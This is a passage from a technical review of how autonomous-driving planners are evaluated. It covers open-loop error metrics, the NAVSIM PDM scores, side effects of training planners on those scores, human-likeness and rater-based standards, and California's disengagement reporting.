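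The table gives correlations with the success ratio in a town and weather that the models had not seen in training. It omits the signs of the correlations because a lower error always went with more success.

| Measure computed on recordings | Correlation with success ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error, front camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
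| Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong direction (left, straight or right) | 0.65 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the expert's steering | 0.64 |

The two extra cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. Errors on these images show whether a model can recover, unlike errors on recordings of a well-placed car.

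Two models had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Codevilla and colleagues also examined two models with similar errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large error in a turn, which did not show in the average. On a steering scale where 1 is full lock, a model that is off by 0.02 on each of 1,000 frames has a mean squared error of 0.0004. A model that steers perfectly on 999 frames and is off by 0.63 on the last has the same error, but it may miss a turn and hit a wall.

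The researchers then took twelve groups of two to four models and checked whether the model with the lowest error in each group was also the best driver. With squared error, it was the best driver in six groups, whereas random choice would have found the best driver in four or five. With the relative error in the last row of the table, it was the best driver in ten.

These correlations leave out the half of the models with the worst errors, and narrowing the range usually lowers a correlation. Prediction error may therefore separate bad models from good ones better than the table suggests. Two closed-loop measures, the share of the distance completed and the number of kilometres between infractions, correlated with each other at only 0.44, so no single offline measure could have predicted both perfectly.

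### Planners that do not look at the road

For years, researchers compared camera-based planners by their prediction error on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. In 2023 and 2024, critics showed that this comparison was seriously flawed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* recounts that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best planners, even though it had no information about the road, other vehicles or traffic lights.

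This is possible because a car's motion over the next few seconds depends heavily on its current motion. Suppose a human driving at 10 m/s sees a red light and starts braking at 1 m/s². If the braking stays constant, the car covers 10 × 3 − ½ × 1 × 3² = 25.5 metres over the next three seconds. A network can compute this from speed and acceleration alone, without detecting the light, because the deceleration already reflects the human's response to it. In a closed-loop test no human starts braking, so the same network would drive through the red light.

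Guan and colleagues warn that a camera-based planner can learn the same shortcut when its inputs include the car's own motion. Its low error is then weak evidence that it uses its cameras well. The published nuScenes errors were also not always comparable, because Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that studies had used the same names for measures they computed differently, for example by averaging over time in different ways.

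Newer planners show no clear link between prediction error and closed-loop results either. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* lists both for seven methods. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the values in its table give −0.14. With only seven methods, both correlations are too weak to establish a link.

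Prediction error may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. The same paper cites a Waymo study in which researchers added data and computing power to one family of models, and closed-loop failures fell predictably as prediction error fell. The relationship did not hold across different families.

### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on harder routes. Codevilla and colleagues had let the expert control the throttle and brakes, so their models only steered. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of TransFuser on the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark. TransFuser plans a path and so determines speed as well.

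The share of frames with the wrong direction, which had correlated at 0.65 with the success ratio in the earlier study, correlated at only 0.22 with the driving score. The relative-error measure correlated at 0.56, and the best existing measure at about 0.61.

One proposed score gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by running the model several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and computing the variance u of the outputs. Each error then counts in proportion to u^γ, where γ is an adjustable exponent. An error on an empty straight road, where the outputs barely vary between runs, counts for much less than the same error at a confusing junction.

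This raised the correlation by 0.08, or 13%, to 0.69. Measuring uncertainty instead with several separately trained models raised it to 0.80. Some of the gain may come from fitting, because the new measure has adjustable weights and plain errors do not. The 82 variants also include copies that drove with 10% to 30% of the network disabled. These widen the range of driving quality, which tends to raise correlations.

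Aich and colleagues also tested the weighted error on small physical vehicles. Indoors, where a vehicle had to respond to traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, the weighted error predicted every closed-loop measure best. On longer outdoor routes, it predicted the success ratio best, but plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. Nobody has yet shown that the weighting helps with full-sized cars.

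### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, also uses recorded drives, but it scores what would happen if the car followed the policy's plan, not how far the plan is from the human driver's path. The policy receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction such as "turn left", and it plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then follows the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The policy cannot revise its plan along the way, so the test is still open-loop.

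The result is the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without such a collision, 0.5 after hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 after hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
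- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision at its current speed and heading, and otherwise 0.
- C (comfort) is 1 if the car stays within the nuPlan comfort limits that Bench2Drive also uses, and otherwise 0.

Suppose a cyclist is crossing ahead and the rule-based planner could safely cover 30 metres. One plan covers 24 metres smoothly but comes within 0.7 seconds of hitting the cyclist. It passes NC, DAC and comfort but fails TTC. Its progress is 24/30 = 0.8, so its score is (5 × 0.8 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.50. The table compares this plan with three alternatives.

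| Plan | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 24 metres, passing close to the cyclist | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Brake earlier and cover 18 metres | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Stand still | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Hit the cyclist | – | – | 0 |

Here the formula ranks a stationary car above a crash, which the CARLA driving score and most of the rewards examined by Knox and colleagues do not. But a policy that scores either 1 or 0 in each scene still outscores a stationary car if it crashes in fewer than five scenes out of twelve. At four seconds per scene, that limit is about one crash for every ten seconds of driving.

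NAVSIM also addresses the shortcut found on nuScenes. In its unfiltered recordings, a car that drove straight at constant speed scored 78.7 out of 100, against 90.9 for the human drivers. NAVSIM removes scenes in which this car scored above 80 and those in which the human scored below 80, often because of labelling errors. On the filtered training scenes, the constant-speed car scores 22.4 and the humans score 94.9. On the test scenes, a network that sees only the car's own motion scores 66, well below TransFuser's 84.

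### The extended score and synthetic follow-up scenes

The original PDM score does not penalise running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Dauner and colleagues had tried to include traffic lights, but errors in the light data made many human drivers appear to run red lights. The second version of NAVSIM adds both checks:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC)/16

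DDC checks whether the car drives in the correct direction, TLC checks whether it obeys traffic lights, and LK checks whether it keeps to its lane. HC checks comfort over the recorded past and the plan together, and EC checks whether successive plans agree closely enough for a smooth ride.

The extended score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains. A policy is therefore not penalized for leaving its lane to pass a parked van if the human did the same, but it could also avoid a penalty for running a red light that the human ran. NAVSIM's developers later corrected this filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) separately marks scores computed before the correction because they are not comparable with later ones.

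The second version also has a harder test, navhard, which partly addresses the policy's inability to react to its own mistakes. The policy first plans from the original recording. It then plans again from synthetic images of the same place, rendered from other positions a car might have reached. Follow-up scenes count more if they start near the end of the policy's first plan. *MomADv2* (2026) describes the final score as the product of the two stages' scores, so a policy that scores 75 on the original scenes and 60 on the follow-ups gets about 45.

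This method, called pseudo-simulation, tests recovery without running a full simulator. But the designers render the follow-up images before the test begins, so the policy can only encounter situations that those images show.

### Eight methods on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also compared PDM scores with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive for eight methods that had published results on both.

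| Method | Collision check (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

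The two scores put 25 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order, for a rank correlation of 0.90. Progress was the best single predictor of driving score, at 0.83, while the collision check reached 0.45. Comfort was not useful as a predictor because every method scored at least 99.9 on it.

SafeDrive has the best collision check but falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to the time-outs and slow-driving penalties that cautious methods incur in a closed loop. Two details in the paper count against this explanation. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two methods that overtook it. And the driving scores come from Bench2Drive's standard protocol, which reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may still lose points by waiting for gaps that never come, but these figures don't show it.

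With only eight methods, a single method can change the correlations considerably. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the correlation for the collision check from 0.45 to 0.67. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.55 to 0.98 for the PDM score, 0.3 to 0.97 for progress, and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision check. These intervals overlap too much to establish that progress predicts closed-loop driving better than the collision check does.

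Dauner and colleagues suggest that the collision check might also predict poorly because it covers only four seconds and misses collisions that take longer to develop. They compared PDM scores with closed-loop results for about 150 simpler planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. Scores for a four-second plan matched the results of a 15-second closed-loop drive less well on collisions and near-collisions than on progress or comfort. The match on collisions and near-collisions improved when the closed-loop drive also lasted only four seconds.

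The eight methods also differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and most of the driving scores come from single runs. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a method with a PDM score of 92 usually drives better in CARLA than one with 83. It is little help in choosing between methods two or three points apart, since SafeDrive scored 3.0 points higher than Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM but 7.1 points lower on Bench2Drive.

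### Training on the score itself

The evidence above is about using the score to compare policies, but researchers now also use it to train them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes PDM and extended scores as a common reward for policies that have already learned by imitation. Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge by learning to predict the results of several of the score's checks for each path in a list of candidates, then using those predictions to choose a path. It scored 92.7, compared with 84.8 for the baseline.

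Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, dropped imitation altogether. For every training scene, they computed the extended score of 16,384 candidate paths, each four seconds long. In scene s, the training raises

Σ π(a|s) Ψ(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses path a. Ψ is the path's extended score, minus a penalty if the path fits badly with the previous plan, rescaled to average zero. High-scoring paths thus become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Human driving still has some influence, because the candidates are typical paths from recorded drives.

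On the ordinary test scenes, ZTRS had an extended score of 86.2, slightly below the best imitation-based method in the comparison (87.1) and well below the human drivers (90.3). On navhard, it scored 45.5, the highest of the compared methods that drive from sensor data.

Training on a score can change any behaviour the score doesn't measure. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the PDM score misses by building 42 pairs of plans that differed in driving direction but matched closely on everything the score measures. The wrong-way plans travelled 8.8 metres against traffic on average, yet the mean scores differed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

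They then compared published planners before and after training on the PDM score or a similar reward. The score of ReCogDrive-2B, a planner built on a vision-language model, rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 98.0% to 96.7%. Its plans also became rougher, with their average peak acceleration rising from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². In the simulated car, average peak acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² because the controller smoothed the plans. The score is computed only from the smoothed motion, so it hardly penalised the rougher plans.

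The comfort check does little to favor smooth plans, since plans failed it in only 0.14% of the researchers' tests. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of one planner's 800 candidate plans tied for the highest PDM score, even though some of the tied plans were much more jagged than others.

Training on the score does not always cause such side effects. NoRD, another planner in the study, improved its score from 73.8 to 84.6, kept to the correct side of the road more often and planned smoother paths. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct.

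### Scoring higher than the human drivers

On the NAVSIM test scenes, the human drivers have a PDM score of 94.8. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 95.5, apparently the highest so far, for a planner trained without human demonstrations. The parts of the score show where its lead comes from:

| | Human drivers | TerraTransfer++ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 87.5 | 96.9 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 92.2 |
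| PDM score | 94.8 | 95.5 |

Progress has a weight of 5/12, so the planner's extra 9.4 points of progress add about 3.9 to its score, while its lower time-to-collision result subtracts about 3.3. The planner outscores the human drivers because it covers more distance, even though it comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision in about 8% of scenes and the humans never do.

Some of the close calls may be less dangerous than they look, because the recorded vehicles cannot slow down or make room. The humans' lower progress isn't necessarily a fault either. A driver who slows down because a child is standing near the kerb loses progress points even if the child never steps into the road.

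The designers also raised the average human score by removing scenes in which the human scored below 80. A planner that scores above the human average of 94.8 therefore does better than the humans by this formula in the remaining scenes, but that doesn't establish that it drives better than people do.

### Whether the gains carry over

Li and colleagues tested ZTRS in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, without further training. It completed 42.6% of the route on average, compared with 38.0% for GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that, unlike ZTRS, also imitates humans. On the simulator's composite score, which combines route completion with safety and comfort checks, ZTRS scored 28.9 and GTRS-Dense 28.6. ZTRS did better in the easy and hard scenarios, and GTRS-Dense did better in the medium and extreme ones. Training on the reward alone produced a planner that was about as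 good in a closed loop, but not clearly better. The composite score also shares four checks with ZTRS's training reward, so it isn't a fully independent test.

Zhu and colleagues, who had not developed the planners they tested, ran them in 288 difficult scenes and had each one make a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one version of the experiment, a simulated controller followed each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, the simulator moved the car exactly along the plan. The table gives mean PDM scores before and after optimisation. For TOAD, optimisation means searching for a plan with a high predicted score, and for the others it means further training.

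| Planner | Controller follows the plan | Car moves exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

After training, all five planners improved with the controller, but three became much worse without it. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes without the controller, up from 26 before training, while with the controller the number fell from 66 to 27.

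Qwen-Drive's plans suggest how this happens. In earlier runs without the controller, 83% of the trained planner's plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car followed each plan for only half a second, and the next plan usually called for a higher speed than the previous one had predicted, so the car could keep postponing its braking until it left the road. In NAVSIM, the planner plans only once, so the car always brakes when planned.

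The results with the controller are more relevant to real cars, which cannot jump exactly to a planned position. They are good evidence that the gains persist under repeated planning in short drives. However, the test scored the planners on the same PDM score they had optimised, or a close variant of it, and the other vehicles still did not react. The results without the controller show that the gains depend on software outside the policy, much as UniAD's Bench2Drive score depended on a steering override.

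The gains were also much smaller on navhard. Further training lowered the final scores of the two ReCogDrive planners by 0.8 points each and raised Qwen-Drive's by 0.3, but these changes were all too small to distinguish from zero. NoRD again improved clearly, by 7.9 points.

Bench2Drive uses a different score and traffic that reacts. Yang and colleagues list results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for three policies that were trained further after imitation. EvaDrive matches the human drivers on NAVSIM with a PDM score of 94.9, but its driving score on Bench2Drive is only 65.0. DriveDPO has 90.0 and 62.0, and AutoVLA has 89.1 and 78.8. Adding these three to the earlier eight methods lowers the rank correlation between the two scores from 0.90 to 0.63. The versions tested on the two benchmarks may differ, and three policies are a small sample. But EvaDrive has the highest PDM score of the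 eleven and only the seventh-highest driving score, which is what one would expect if optimisation had weakened the link between the two.

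## Human driving and human ratings as the standard

Most scores computed in simulators and from recordings depend on formulas that researchers wrote. They can instead let people set the standard, by treating good driving as either what people do or what people approve of. These two standards can conflict, since a commuter who tailgates every morning may still object when a taxi does it.

### How the realism score works

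The driverless taxi company Waymo runs a public competition that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. Each entry receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Engineers can test a driving policy among such simulated road users.

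The realism score measures how likely the recorded behaviour is under the entry's simulations. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure nine features of each road user's movement. Four describe its motion (speed, acceleration, turning rate and turning acceleration). Three concern other objects (distance to the nearest one, time to collision, and whether a collision happens). Two concern the road (distance to its edge, and whether the road user leaves it).
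2. For each feature, pool the values from all 32 simulations into a histogram.
3. For each recorded value xₜ, find q(xₜ), the share of simulated values in the same bin, and average over the T moments: m = exp((1/T) Σ log q(xₜ)).
4. Take a weighted average of the nine results, with extra weight on collisions and road departures.

Even simulations that copy the recording exactly score below 1. Suppose a recorded car travels at 5 m/s for four seconds and at 10 m/s for the next four. If all 32 simulations copy it exactly, each speed gets half of the histogram, so m is 0.5 for speed. In the 2023 results, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. The best entry scored 0.645, and a simulation in which every road user keeps their last speed and heading scored 0.287.

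The realism score can rank entries differently from prediction error, which is the distance from the recorded path. An entry called MTR+++ averaged 2.1 metres from the recorded paths and the winning entry averaged 3.9 metres, but the winner had the higher realism score, 0.645 against 0.608. An entry can let a car give way in some simulations and go first in others, and get credit if the recorded driver did either.

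*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) points out that the realism features largely overlap with the comfort, collision and road-area checks in the nuPlan benchmark's hand-written score. However, a car that keeps an enormous gap to the vehicle ahead passes a time-to-collision check but loses realism points because people don't drive that way.

### A faultless driver near the bottom of the table

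A higher realism score does not always mean better driving. Cornelisse (2025), in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, calls a policy human-like if its behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. Such a policy should coordinate more easily with people on real roads. Cornelisse credits the realism score with capturing interactions between road users without requiring exact copies of their paths. But in the version Cornelisse analysed, collisions and road departures each make up a quarter of the score, and the score records only whether each occurred at any point in a simulation.

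To show the effect, Cornelisse added artificial collisions to recordings that had no collisions or road departures. Exact copies of the original recordings score 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations lowered the score to 0.57, a loss of the full quarter. Adding a collision at every moment of a single simulation hardly changed the score.

In 5,000 scenes chosen at random from the recordings, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, because the dataset covers ordinary driving. A simulated road user has to reproduce these apparent collisions to get a perfect score.

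Cornelisse then scored an imaginary "superhuman" policy on these scenes, one that copies every human path exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the competition's leaderboard.

This result probably overstates how much avoiding errors lowers the score. If each missing event removes a quarter of that road user's score, the error rates above would lower the average by only 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163) ≈ 0.05. Some of the gap between 0.82 and 0.72 may therefore come from the different scenes, and the leaderboard uses different scenes again. But removing the errors clearly lowers the score. A rise from 0.29 to 0.65 means that traffic has become much more human-like, while a small rise near the top may only mean that an entry reproduces labelling errors more closely.

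The score also ignores timing. A car that waits three seconds and then drives has the same speed histogram as one that drives and then stops for three seconds, even if a pedestrian was crossing only at the start.

Montali and colleagues designed the score for simulated traffic, not for choosing a policy to put on the road. Human mistakes belong in the standard for that purpose, because a simulator without distracted drivers would make the car under test look safer than it is. They warn that entries that filter out collisions may also be removing rare human behaviour. Cornelisse acknowledges this purpose but would still assess collisions and human likeness separately. Cars would be required to avoid collisions in ordinary driving, and likeness would be measured by how they yield, negotiate and accept gaps in traffic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic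 Modeling* (2026) partly follows this approach by reporting the rates of abnormal events for all moving road users alongside the realism score.

### Comparing rewards by distance from a human drive

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), a study at Volkswagen, also uses resemblance to human driving to compare reward functions. In each planning cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidate manoeuvres and, among those that meet its safety constraints, follows the one with the highest reward. The reward is a weighted sum of twelve features, such as jerk, closeness to the kerb and the difference from the target speed. An expert normally sets the weights by hand, which is tedious.

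Rosbach and colleagues learned the weights from human driving instead. They assumed that a person picks manoeuvre π with a probability proportional to exp(−θ · f(π)), where f(π) lists the manoeuvre's feature values and θ the weights. Training adjusts θ until the expected features match those of the human drive. They then compared the learned and expert-tuned rewards by

d = ∫ αₜ ‖hₜ − pₜ‖ dt

where hₜ is the human's position and heading at time t, pₜ is the planner's, and αₜ gives the more distant future a different weight from the near future.

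Learning that started from the expert's weights reduced the mean distance by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curves. Learning that started from random weights reduced it by 73% and 43%, compared with those random weights. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that learned rewards can outperform manually tuned ones.

The evidence for this is limited. The expert tuned one reward for general driving, while each learned reward specialised in either straight or curved roads. The researchers switched off the recognition of other road users and reset the car to the human's position after every planning cycle, so its errors could not build up. They also used d to select the training examples, which were the planner's candidates closest to the human drive. The smaller distance shows that the training achieved its aim, but not that passengers would prefer the result. Yang and colleagues point out that two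 paths can be equally far from a human's even if one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking.

### Matching people who crash

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues trained policies to imitate 47 people who had driven badly in a game based on highway-env. The players crashed in 72.4% of their 4,089 episodes. They achieved the goal of overtaking every car in only 16.0%, and ran out of fuel in most of the rest.

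The game encourages this because its score grows with the square of speed, up to 144 points per second. A collision deducts 200 points, the amount earned in about 1.4 seconds at top speed. A crash also ends the episode, but nobody gets hurt. The players' crash rate is therefore weak evidence of how they drive on a road.

Kim and colleagues held back eight episodes per player, 72.9% of which ended in a crash. They measured how often each policy predicted the player's action, then let it drive and compared its crash rate with the player's. The table gives their results for four methods and adds two invented drivers for comparison.

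| Driver | Actions predicted correctly | Mean gap in crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 62.9% | 0.163 |
| SC-AIRL, the study's method | 71.8% | 0.170 |
| Behaviour cloning | 79.4% | 0.257 |
| GAIL | 61.1% | 0.270 |
| Invented: always crashes | – | 0.271 |
| Invented: never crashes | – | 0.729 |

By this measure, a driver who crashes every time resembles the players far more than one who never crashes. GAIL and behaviour cloning have gaps so close to 0.271 that they probably crashed in nearly every episode. The difference between AIRL and SC-AIRL is too small to matter. With only eight human episodes per player, even a perfect imitator would have a gap of about 0.12 by chance.

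Accuracy in predicting the players' actions is no safer a standard. The players did nothing at 79.4% of the moments in these episodes, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would score as well as behaviour cloning, the best method in the table, and better than SC-AIRL.

Reproducing crashes suits Kim and colleagues' aim of studying how far ahead people plan and how this relates to anxiety and impulsivity. Even so, they supplemented imitation with an explicit penalty for each collision when training AIRL and SC-AIRL. In a separate test on new traffic, SC-AIRL still crashed in about 83% of episodes, more often than the players. Closer imitation would therefore have made it safer, but only until its crash rate fell to theirs, and any further drop would have counted as worse imitation.

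### Short of human level and beyond it

Resemblance to human driving is a useful standard because every second of recorded driving supplies a target. Researchers can compare policies on millions of moments without asking anyone's opinion, and others can repeat the calculation. The standard also covers habits that nobody has managed to put into a formula, such as how far to creep forward at a junction to show that you intend to go. Other drivers rely on such habits, and the driver behind a car that brakes for every parked van may not expect it to stop, even if it never hits anything.

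In *S2O*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2024) argue against using human driving as the standard for three reasons: the recorded path is only one of many acceptable paths and not necessarily the best, experienced drivers make mistakes, and automated driving aims to surpass people, not match them. The realism score partly addresses the first objection by comparing distributions instead of paths, but it doesn't address the other two. The lane-change study by the other Wang and colleagues had the same problem because it judged step counts by their closeness to the expert's.

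These objections matter more as the policies improve. If two policies both drive worse than people, the more human-like one is probably better. If both are already safer than people, the less human-like one may be harder to predict, or it may make fewer human mistakes, and only a separate measure of safety can show which. Recorded drivers also respond to their own incentives, as the players did, so a driver who is late for work does not show how passengers want a taxi to behave.

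### Asking people to rate the options

Researchers can ask people which of several paths they approve of, instead of recording what a driver did. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset built for this purpose. It contains 4,021 twenty-second drives with unusual events, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Such events make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Raters judged paths in 1,984 of the drives. Waymo published the ratings for 479 of these and kept the other 1,505 to test competition entries.

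The raters are trained staff, not passengers or other road users. They watch the whole drive and pick the moment when the critical event first becomes visible and the car has started to respond. A program proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen. The raters choose three of these, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

The raters see camera images, a map and the positions of all other road users, and can step through time to check how each path fits with what the others did next. This is far more information than the overhead drawings gave in the poll of about twenty people, but seeing what happened next also gives the raters hindsight. A careful driver slows down beside a parked bus in case someone steps out, and a rater who knows that nobody did may see the braking as unnecessary.

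Each path starts with 10 points. Raters subtract two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. They can subtract more when a path has several faults. Under the basic deductions, a path with one near miss scores 8, the same as a path where the car brakes needlessly once and hesitates once. The ratings therefore depend on weights that researchers chose, much as a hand-written reward does, although the raters decide what counts as a fault.

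### From rated paths to a policy's score

A policy's path will rarely match one of the three rated paths exactly, so the rater feedback score measures how close it comes. Each rated path has one rectangular zone around its position after three seconds and another around its position after five. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the three-second zone extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres ahead and behind, and the five-second zone extends 1.8 metres to each side and 7.2 metres ahead and behind. At walking pace, these distances are halved.

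Let s be the path's rating and e the policy's sideways or lengthwise distance from it, as a multiple of the zone's limit, whichever is greater. The policy earns

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

The path being scored gets the full rating inside the zone. Outside it, the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the limit. The final score is the average of the best results among the three rated paths at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

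Suppose a cyclist wobbles ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s. Raters give 10 to a path that passes wide and 8 to one that brakes and stays behind. A policy plans to pass wide. After three seconds, its plan is 1.2 metres to the side of the top-rated path, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 6.3. After five seconds, it is inside the zone and scores 10, which gives an average of about 8.2. If the human driver braked, this plan would be many metres from the recorded path and have a large prediction error, even though raters approve of the manoeuvre.

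Because the minimum score is 4, the score cannot distinguish an odd plan from a disastrous one. A plan that turns the wrong way gets 4, and so does a sensible plan that lies far from all three rated paths. A plan that drives into the cyclist also gets at least 4.

### Ratings and distance disagree

Xu and colleagues compared the rater feedback score with average distance from the recorded path for 19 competition entries and found only a mild link. WayNet had one of the smallest distances, 2.8 metres, but a much lower rating than most entries. HMVLM was further from the recorded paths than many entries, yet its rating was near the top.

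In the results to October 2025, the entries with detailed reports scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Poutine scored highest with 7.986, followed by UniPlan with 7.779, HMVLM with 7.736 and DiffusionLTF with 7.717. A policy that scored the maximum of 10 in two-thirds of scenes and the minimum of 4 in the rest would get about the same average as Poutine. Given this range and 1,505 test scenes, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.07. Poutine's lead over UniPlan is therefore probably real, but the differences among the next three could easily be due to chance.

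Poutine also used the rater feedback score as its training reward, while AutoVLA, which scored 7.556, used distance from the recorded path. Xu and colleagues think the choice of reward explains much of the difference in scores. If so, Poutine's lead is weaker evidence that it drives better.

To check the rater feedback score, the researchers improved a simple model one step at a time, adding training on rare events, more cameras, and several attempts at each plan. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, as they expected. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since many other measures would probably also improve. A stronger check would test whether highly rated policies also do well in a closed loop. The score is open-loop because simulating the cameras realistically would have been too expensive.

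The score still has advantages over composite scores such as the PDM score. It doesn't require a list of every object's position, which is hard to produce for a flock of birds. Raters can also approve of a car briefly leaving the road to avoid a crash, even though its PDM score would be zero.

### Learning a formula from ratings

The rater feedback score works only at moments that people have already rated. Wang, Ke and colleagues rate new drives with a formula fitted to about 40,000 ratings of roughly 1,000 driving cases. They score each drive separately on safety, time, comfort and energy use. A classifier then assigns the drive to a quality level, and each level has its own fitted weights for the four scores.

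The formula's predictions differed from the human ratings by an average of 4.58 points out of 100, about a third less than the predictions of the methods the researchers compared it with. That is accurate enough to tell a good policy from a poor one, but not to rank policies two or three points apart. The researchers also added a separate collision penalty to put safety first, so the ratings did not determine every weight.

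Both methods depend on what people are asked to judge. Yang and colleagues point out that training on preferences may improve the policy only a little if the paths people compare don't involve a real trade-off, such as comfort against safety. Preferences also differ between people, and one system in their survey, *Drive My Way*, adapts to the habits of individual drivers. A passenger in a hurry and a cyclist beside the car might choose different paths, and an average rating doesn't show that disagreement.

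Nor can ratings of short plans in 1,984 scenes show how often a policy makes a rare but dangerous mistake.

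## Crash rates and other counts from public roads

Once cars drive themselves in traffic, researchers can count their dangerous mistakes directly. Counts of injuries and deaths come closer to the true objective than a simulator's score, but the worst events are so rare that counting them takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. These counts also leave out driving that alarms a regulator without hurting anyone.

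### Counting takeovers

California made companies report disengagements, the moments when a test car stopped driving itself, long before driverless taxis had enough crashes to count. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these mainly as cases where the system detected a failure of its own technology or where safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control.

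The number of disengagements in which the test driver takes over depends heavily on the driver. Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over only when a collision seems likely, and they do so 10 times. The other tells its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes close, and they do so 200 times. The first company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 500, although both cars follow the same policy. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty roads, or by asking drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous.

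The reports also covered only cars being tested. A California State Assembly paper puts the total at just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, while Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in the state since 2023 under its commercial service permit.

In new rules adopted in April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement to report deactivations of self-driving systems. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that companies had to report every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The legal definition of a reportable deactivation was narrower, so companies may have disagreed about what to report.

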